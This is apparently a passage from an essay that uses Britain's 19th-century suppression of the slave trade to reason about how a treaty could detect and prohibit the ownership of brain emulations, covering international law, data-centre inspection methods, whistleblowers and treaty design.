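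Slave imports into Brazil rose from about 20,000 people in 1845 to more than 50,000 a year between 1846 and 1849. In June 1850 British warships began entering Brazilian ports to seize and burn slave ships, and one warship exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time its police enforced it. About 3,000 slaves arrived in 1851 and fewer than 1,000 in 1852.

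*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* calls it half a myth that Brazil gave in because Britain sent gunboats, the simple lesson that politicians and historians have drawn. The naval campaign had failed for years, and so had Brazil's 1831 law. By 1850 the Brazilian government was strong enough to police its coast, and its leaders had their own reasons to do so. Many planters owed money to slave traders, and some Brazilians blamed slave ships for an outbreak of yellow fever. Still, the new law came less than three months after the raids began, so the raids probably determined when Brazil acted, even if they didn't determine whether it would act.

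Cuba's slave trade lasted until 1867. American ships had carried much of it, and in 1862, during the Civil War, the United States finally let Britain search them. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic trade, but they include the coercion of Brazil and Cuba in those efforts. The trade ended in both places because a government that had permitted or ignored it decided to stop it.

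### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the campaign, mostly to disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. The items in their table add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference equals the 0.17 for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with goods that British merchants used to sell to slave traders.

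Ships, courts and diplomats account for only 0.05 per cent. Nearly all the rest of the cost is business that Britain gave up, such as carrying slaves and supplying its Caribbean sugar colonies, plus the higher price of sugar at home. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, 0.05 per cent would be $15 billion a year and 1.78 per cent would be $534 billion. Inspectors might likewise cost a protecting state little compared with what its companies would lose by doing without the work of owned emulations.

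Kaufmann and Pape think Britain paid for its campaign against the slave trade because of domestic politics. Religious Dissenters wanted to rid their own country of corruption, including the slave trade, and when the main parties were evenly matched, each needed Dissenters' votes. Gwee and Tan, whose study is discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), looked at parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that moral conviction explained support for the patrols better than anything else. A campaign for emulations could also gain support from free emulations, who might be able to vote.

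French and American politicians suspected that Britain's patrols were a pretext for controlling the sea, and the dispute over searches helped to damage relations with France for years. A government that asked to inspect a rival's data centres would meet the same suspicion, with better reason, because its inspectors might see the rival's most valuable AI work.

### British owners in Brazil

In 1843 Britain also made it a crime for its subjects to buy or sell slaves anywhere in the world. The act let them keep slaves they already lawfully owned, and it didn't stop them from hiring slaves who belonged to someone else.

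The St John d'el Rey Mining Company, headquartered in London, ran a gold mine at Morro Velho in Brazil. In 1845 it hired 385 slaves from a failed British mining company, on terms that should have freed them after 14 years. The term ended in 1859, but the company kept them enslaved for two more decades. Joaquim Nabuco, a Brazilian politician, exposed the case in 1879, and a Brazilian court later freed the survivors.

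A protecting state that copied the 1843 act would leave the same gap, because the insurer has never bought the emulated lawyer. It pays the firm for her work by the hour, much as the mine paid for hired slaves. To close the gap, a ban would have to cover hiring and any other arrangement that gave a company the benefit of an emulation's work.

### Why a mind file is harder to intercept than a slave ship

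Slave ships were easier to identify than a data centre running emulations would be. A slave ship had to spend weeks at sea with several hundred people on board. An officer could count them, and sailors claimed to smell some slavers from a mile or more downwind. Even an empty ship carried shackles and more water casks than its crew needed. Satellite images of the firm's data centre show the roof, the cooling equipment and the power lines, but not whether it is running a language model, a weather forecast or 20 copies of the lawyer, because none of these needs distinctive equipment.

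Blocking imports would also hurt an owner of emulations less than it hurt Brazil's planters. They depended on slave ships because deaths among their slaves outnumbered births, so a blockade hurt them within years. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, but by 1860 births had raised its enslaved population from about 1.2 million to almost 4 million. A population of emulations would be more like the American one, since an owner can copy the people he already has. Blocking imports of files would do little after the first few had arrived, though blocking imports of hardware would limit how many copies an owner could run.

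Each captured slave also had only one body, so when the navy took a ship into Sierra Leone, its owner lost everyone on board. If officers seized a ship carrying the lawyer's file on hard drives, they would free whoever was on the drives, but the firm could send another copy the next day.

### What international law allows today

States have since accepted some of what Scott refused. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the ship of engaging in the slave trade. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation. The convention lets any state seize a pirate ship and try the crew, but it gives no such power over slave ships, so the boarding state would normally need the consent of the ship's flag state to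 do either. Under Article 99, a slave who takes refuge on any ship, whatever its flag, is automatically free.

These rules don't apply on land or in a state's territorial waters, so they would matter most for a floating data centre, and only if a court accepted that emulations could be slaves. Article 99 might be surprisingly easy to use, though. If a protecting state's warship were within radio range of the data centre, the lawyer could "take refuge" by transmitting herself to it.

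Universal jurisdiction lets a state try someone for certain grave crimes wherever he committed them and whatever his nationality. In 2021 a court in Frankfurt sentenced an Iraqi man to life imprisonment for genocide and other crimes. He had enslaved a Yazidi woman and her five-year-old daughter in Iraq, where the girl died. Neither he nor his victims were German. Greek police had arrested him in 2019 and sent him to Germany. A protecting state could try the lawyer's owner in the same way if he travelled, but it would have to persuade other states that the lawyer was a person. Otherwise, many would see the trial as an attempt to impose its law on foreigners.

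The raids of 1850 would now be illegal. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A few governments, including Britain's, also claim a right to intervene to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, but most governments reject it. The United States and China, the two countries best equipped to run emulations in large numbers, could each veto any Security Council resolution authorising force against them.

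Force would also be a poor way to free anyone. Bombing the data centre would destroy the instances running in it, but the firm's backups elsewhere would survive. Soldiers who captured it intact could free those instances, but they would have to find every other copy to end the firm's ownership. The remaining option is to get the host country to agree to inspections, as Britain got Portugal and Spain to agree to searches of their ships.

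### Recognising an emulation from outside the building

Almost all research on inspecting data centres is about AI models, because governments may one day want to check that rivals are not secretly training dangerous ones. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They warn that much of the equipment either does not exist yet or has not been thoroughly tested against attack. Ben Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic and think states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology.

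An inspector looking for emulations might start with records of who bought which chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would make states register and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. By the 2026 essay's estimate, one emulation needs 1,250 times that. Faster chips would not help an owner stay under the threshold, because it is set in computing power rather than number of chips. But if programmers made emulations 1,250 times less demanding, one could run on unregistered hardware.

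Purchase records show only what a data centre could run, so on their own they would implicate every large AI company, and they would miss smuggled chips. Unusually large purchases of memory might narrow the search a little, because on the roadmap's figures for emulating every neuron and connection, an emulation needs a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic it does. But companies that serve language models to many customers also need a lot of memory.

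A data centre's power use also gives a clue to what it is running. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use jumps up and down. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how these swings can damage the electricity grid. Its remedies, which include batteries and filling the pauses with pointless calculations, would also hide what a site was doing. Demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its customers' waking hours. Owned emulations who work day and night might draw almost the same power all week, but so might a long physics simulation.

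If few data centres ran emulations, even a fairly good test would mostly flag the wrong ones. Suppose ten of the world's 1,000 largest data centres run them, and a test based on power use correctly flags eight of those ten but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 58 sites, of which about 50 would not be running emulations. Such a test would be an acceptable way to choose where to send inspectors, but a very poor basis for sanctions.

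### Looking inside

Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is computing by looking at its machines. They would need the operator's records and a way to check them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of what they were training, so that inspectors could later rerun parts of the work and see whether the operator had described it honestly.

This could work for emulations if the inspectors knew about every chip. Suppose the firm claims to be running a language model but uses 1 per cent of its computing for copies of the lawyer. If inspectors rerun 300 pieces of work chosen at random, the chance that at least one is hers is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences in results because two chips can round the same calculation differently, but the difference between a language model's results and an emulation's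 would be too large for rounding to explain.

Rerunning a minute of the lawyer's day would put her through it again. If she was in pain during that minute, the inspectors would cause another minute of pain. They could reduce the harm by rerunning only a tiny fraction of a second, or by stopping as soon as the calculation failed to match the one the firm had declared.

The firm might also declare the work truthfully but vaguely, as "a model based on neuroscience". Inspectors would then have to decide whether the model was a copy of a particular person. They could compare its wiring with a scan of that person's brain, if they had one, or ask it about events that only the original would remember. The firm could reply that it had trained an ordinary AI model on that person's letters and diaries. And in a state that lets free emulations work, inspectors who found an emulation would still have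 to find out whether anyone owned her.

Inspectors could ask her, but the firm could offer them the one instance in a hundred that would say she was happy, or one that believes she is free. They would do better to choose an instance at random, take a copy of her out of the country with her permission, and talk to the copy there. The copy might still be afraid for those left behind, as relatives of prisoners often are.

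Hanson suggests a way to do this without exposing the firm's secrets. He imagines putting temporary copies of two emulations in a sealed "safe", where one can show the other anything, and letting out only a single yes or no. Inside such a safe, an emulated inspector could examine every file in the data centre and report only whether the firm owned anyone. Both sides would have to trust the safe's hardware and software, a problem Baker and colleagues hope to solve with devices that both governments have checked.

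### Clues in the contracts and witnesses

The lawyer's work might reveal her. In 2013 analysts compared the wording of a crime novel by "Robert Galbraith" with books by several authors and helped show that J. K. Rowling had written it. Software could compare the firm's contracts with documents the lawyer wrote before her scan. Thousands of contracts with the same favourite phrases and the same rare mistake would suggest that copies of one person had drafted them. She might also hide a message in the first letters of successive clauses.

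But the firm could have an AI model reword everything before sending it out. The test could also lead to false accusations, because a free emulation of the same lawyer would write in the same way, and so would a language model trained on her published work. A match would therefore justify little more than an inspection.

Human witnesses may be the best source of evidence. A firm needs people to replace failed chips, pay the electricity bill and deal with clients, and some of them will know what it does. The United States pays people who report serious breaches of securities law between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. A protecting state could offer similar rewards, along with residence permits for informants and their families. Rewards would also attract false reports, and an employee with a grudge could fake a screenshot in minutes, so inspectors would still need to check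 claims against the site's records.

### What a treaty would need

The 1843 act shows why a treaty against owning emulations should ban hiring them from their owners as well as buying them, and Grace James's case shows why a freed person should stay free wherever she goes. The treaty should also ban keeping a paused emulation's file without that person's consent. Otherwise the firm could pause every instance on the day the treaty came into force and wait for a friendlier government.

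The inspectors would need regular access to large sites and a right to visit others at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' warning. No member has ever used this power, partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the member that demanded it. The owner of a chemical plant would have to work fast to hide the evidence in 12 hours, but the firm could pause the emulated lawyer in seconds. So the treaty would also have to require tamper-proof records of what each site had run in the months before a visit.

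The mixed courts relied on drawing lots in some disputed cases. A court that decides disputes over emulations would be better with an odd number of judges, some from countries with no stake in the trade. It should have the power to order an immediate halt to edits and deletions, because a firm that expected to lose might destroy evidence by altering or deleting emulated people.

Paying to free emulations creates a problem that paying to free slaves did not, because emulations can be copied quickly. Britain paid naval officers a bounty for each slave they freed, and in 1833 it promised slave owners £20 million in compensation. If a treaty offered $1,000 for each freed emulation, the firm could make a million copies of the lawyer overnight and claim $1 billion. Any payment to owners should therefore depend on the hardware they give up. The treaty would also have to finance hardware for the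 freed emulations, since legal freedom is of little use to one who can't afford to run. Leaving that to whoever wants their labour would risk exploitation like the unpaid apprenticeships that Britain imposed on the people it rescued.

Finally, the treaty has to deal with countries that don't sign it. The search treaties failed for decades because slavers could switch to the American flag. Members could refuse to buy from non-members or sell them chips, but this would work only if the main chip-making countries joined. If the United States and China both signed, the firm would have trouble finding another host with enough hardware for a large business. If either stayed out, it could protect firms from inspection as the American flag protected slavers from search before 1862, and on a much larger scale.

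### Hanson's doubts about surveillance

Hanson objects that regulating copying worldwide would require surveillance that would be hard to manage. How much surveillance a treaty would need depends on what it is meant to prevent. Inspectors would have to watch large data centres and the chips that go into them to stop companies from running thousands of owned emulations, but they would have to be able to look inside every computer that could run a mind to make sure that nobody anywhere owned even one.

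On 2026 hardware these aims differ little, because even one emulation fills a data centre. If chips became 10,000 times more efficient, an emulation would need less power than an electric kettle. Inspectors would then be looking for a machine small enough to fit in a cupboard, and Hanson's objection would be much stronger. States could more easily set up inspections while emulations still needed industrial buildings, but an agreement that covered only those buildings would become much less effective as the machines got smaller.

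The surveillance would also endanger the people it was meant to protect. Inspectors who could look inside any computer could copy the minds they found there, and a government that wanted its own slaves could use the inspections to do the same. Hanson suggests that temporary emulated police could study private information, report only breaches of the law, and then end before they could misuse what they had seen. A protecting state that treated ending such a copy as homicide could not use this method, and would have to let its inspectors live on and remember the private information they had seen.
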